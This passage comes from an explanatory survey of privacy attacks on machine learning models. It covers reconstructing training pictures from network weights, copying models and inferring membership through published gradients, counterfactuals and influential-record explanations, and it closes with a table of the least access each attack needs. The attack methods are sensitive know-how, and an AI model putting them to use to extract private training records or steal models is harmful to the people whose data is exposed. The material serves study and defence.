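3. Adjust the images and coefficients by gradient descent until the weighted sum of their gradients is as close as possible to the network's weights, with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values.

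The attacker only needs an upper bound on the number of training images, because extra images can have a coefficient of zero or duplicate one another. The slope of a ReLU unit changes abruptly, so Haim and colleagues replace the slope with a smooth curve, much as BPDA does for shattered gradients.

In a test with 20 training points on a circle, the attack recovered all 20 with slight errors. The researchers then trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, labelled as animals or vehicles, and on 500 MNIST digits, labelled as odd or even. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks of this kind recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training pictures. Earlier face inversion attacks had not produced copies of particular training photographs.

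The experimental conditions were narrow. Haim and colleagues trained on all the pictures at once for a million passes, until the loss was below 0.000001, and started the first layer with unusually small weights. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 77.6% of test pictures correctly, even with just two classes. Later work relaxed some of these limits: *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends it to training with weight decay and other loss functions. But *ImpMIA* describes all such attacks as limited to simple models and at most a few thousand training examples. The full CIFAR-10 training set has about 154 million pixel values, far more than the number of weights in these networks.

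The attack also uses some prior knowledge about pictures, since it penalizes impossible pixel values. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) re-examines the method without this kind of knowledge. *ImpMIA* instead gives the attacker a pool of candidate records. The attacker then looks for the candidates that best satisfy the equations, which turns the reconstruction attack into a membership test.

This reconstruction attack and membership inference from boundary distance may expose different people. Reconstruction can recover only pictures on the margin, which have the lowest scores in favour of their correct label. These pictures are often too close to the boundary for the distance attack to flag.

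### Services that explain their predictions

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, often the input gradient, which shows the pixels that affected the score most. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They argue that the term "black-box" is misleading here. The weights stay hidden, but a service that returns gradients gives an attacker much more information than one that returns labels.

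Gradients are most useful for copying a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli and colleagues, 2018) shows that one gradient query reveals all the weights of a linear score. In the earlier example of a ReLU network, f = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), the gradient is (6, −3) wherever the unit is on. A single query in that region gives the ratio between the two weights, including their signs, which took several measurements around a switching point without gradients. For a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, the number of gradient queries Milli and colleagues need grows like h log h, if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. For an attacker who sees only predictions, the number of queries grows at least like dh. With 784 inputs and 32 units, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 160 gradient queries compared with 25,000 predictions.

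Access to gradients also saves many queries in practice. On MNIST, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, an attack called MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million queries. If an attacker can already estimate gradients from precise scores, publishing the gradients mainly reduces the number of queries.

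Published gradients reveal less about membership. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used the variance of a gradient's entries to infer membership. A network is usually more confident about its training records, so their gradients tend to have small entries and low variance. A threshold on this variance identified members in datasets of shopping and hospital records. It failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the variance differs too much between pictures. It also failed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

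Later attacks did better on images. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that uses explanations to decide which parts of a picture to alter, then measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931, and it found 2.2% to 3.7% of members of the training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But altering parts of the picture without using explanations also worked much better than older attacks, so only some of the improvement came from the explanations.

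Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, shows the user a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as a loan application with a slightly higher income. This gives an attacker a ready-made manipulation of the input, and its distance from the original can serve as a sign of whether the original was in the training data. An attack using that distance found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% on one dataset of credit records, but was close to guessing on several others. Counterfactuals are more reliable for copying models, and researchers have used them to recover some decision trees exactly.

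The most direct leak comes from services that explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues found that when the model is queried with a training record, the explanation often includes that same record. When the data had many features, they could recover almost the whole training set by choosing queries that avoided records they had already seen. Unusual records influence training more, so people from minority groups may face a higher risk of disclosure.

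### The least access each attack needs

For each attack, the table lists the least access with which researchers have shown it to work. An attack might also work with less. The targets differ greatly in size and in how much they overfit, so the query counts are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Least access shown to be enough | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, any wrong label | A surrogate trained on similar data, with no queries to the target | Labels or scores make success more likely. Weights let the attacker test perturbations privately |
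| Evasion, chosen label | Labels, with a median of 2.7 million queries on ImageNet | Scores cut the median to 11,550. Weights remove the need for queries |
| Inferring a patient's genes | The model's predictions, the patient's dose and some background facts | Not tested for this model |
| Face inversion | Confidence scores, with about 10,000 queries per step | Weights give exact gradients and make searches with a face generator practical |
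| Membership, distance to the boundary | Labels, with about 2,500 queries per picture | Scores and weights added little on the overfitted networks tested |
| Membership, LiRA | The score for the record, similar data and the training method | Disputed for weights |
| Membership, Inverse Hessian Attack | Weights, training settings and nearly all the other training records | Knowing the last 10% of those records raised true positives from 4% to 19% |
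| Copying a logistic regression | Labels, with up to 100 times as many queries as with scores | Scores allow an exact solution with one query more than the number of features. One input gradient gives all the weights up to scale |
| Recovering a ReLU network's weights | Labels for any chosen input, on small networks | High-precision scores avoid some of the hardest steps. Input gradients greatly reduce the number of queries |
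| Reading training records from an RBF support vector machine | The model file | Nothing, for the support vectors |
| Reconstructing training pictures from a ReLU network | All the weights, for small training sets and simple networks | A pool of candidate records allows a membership test |
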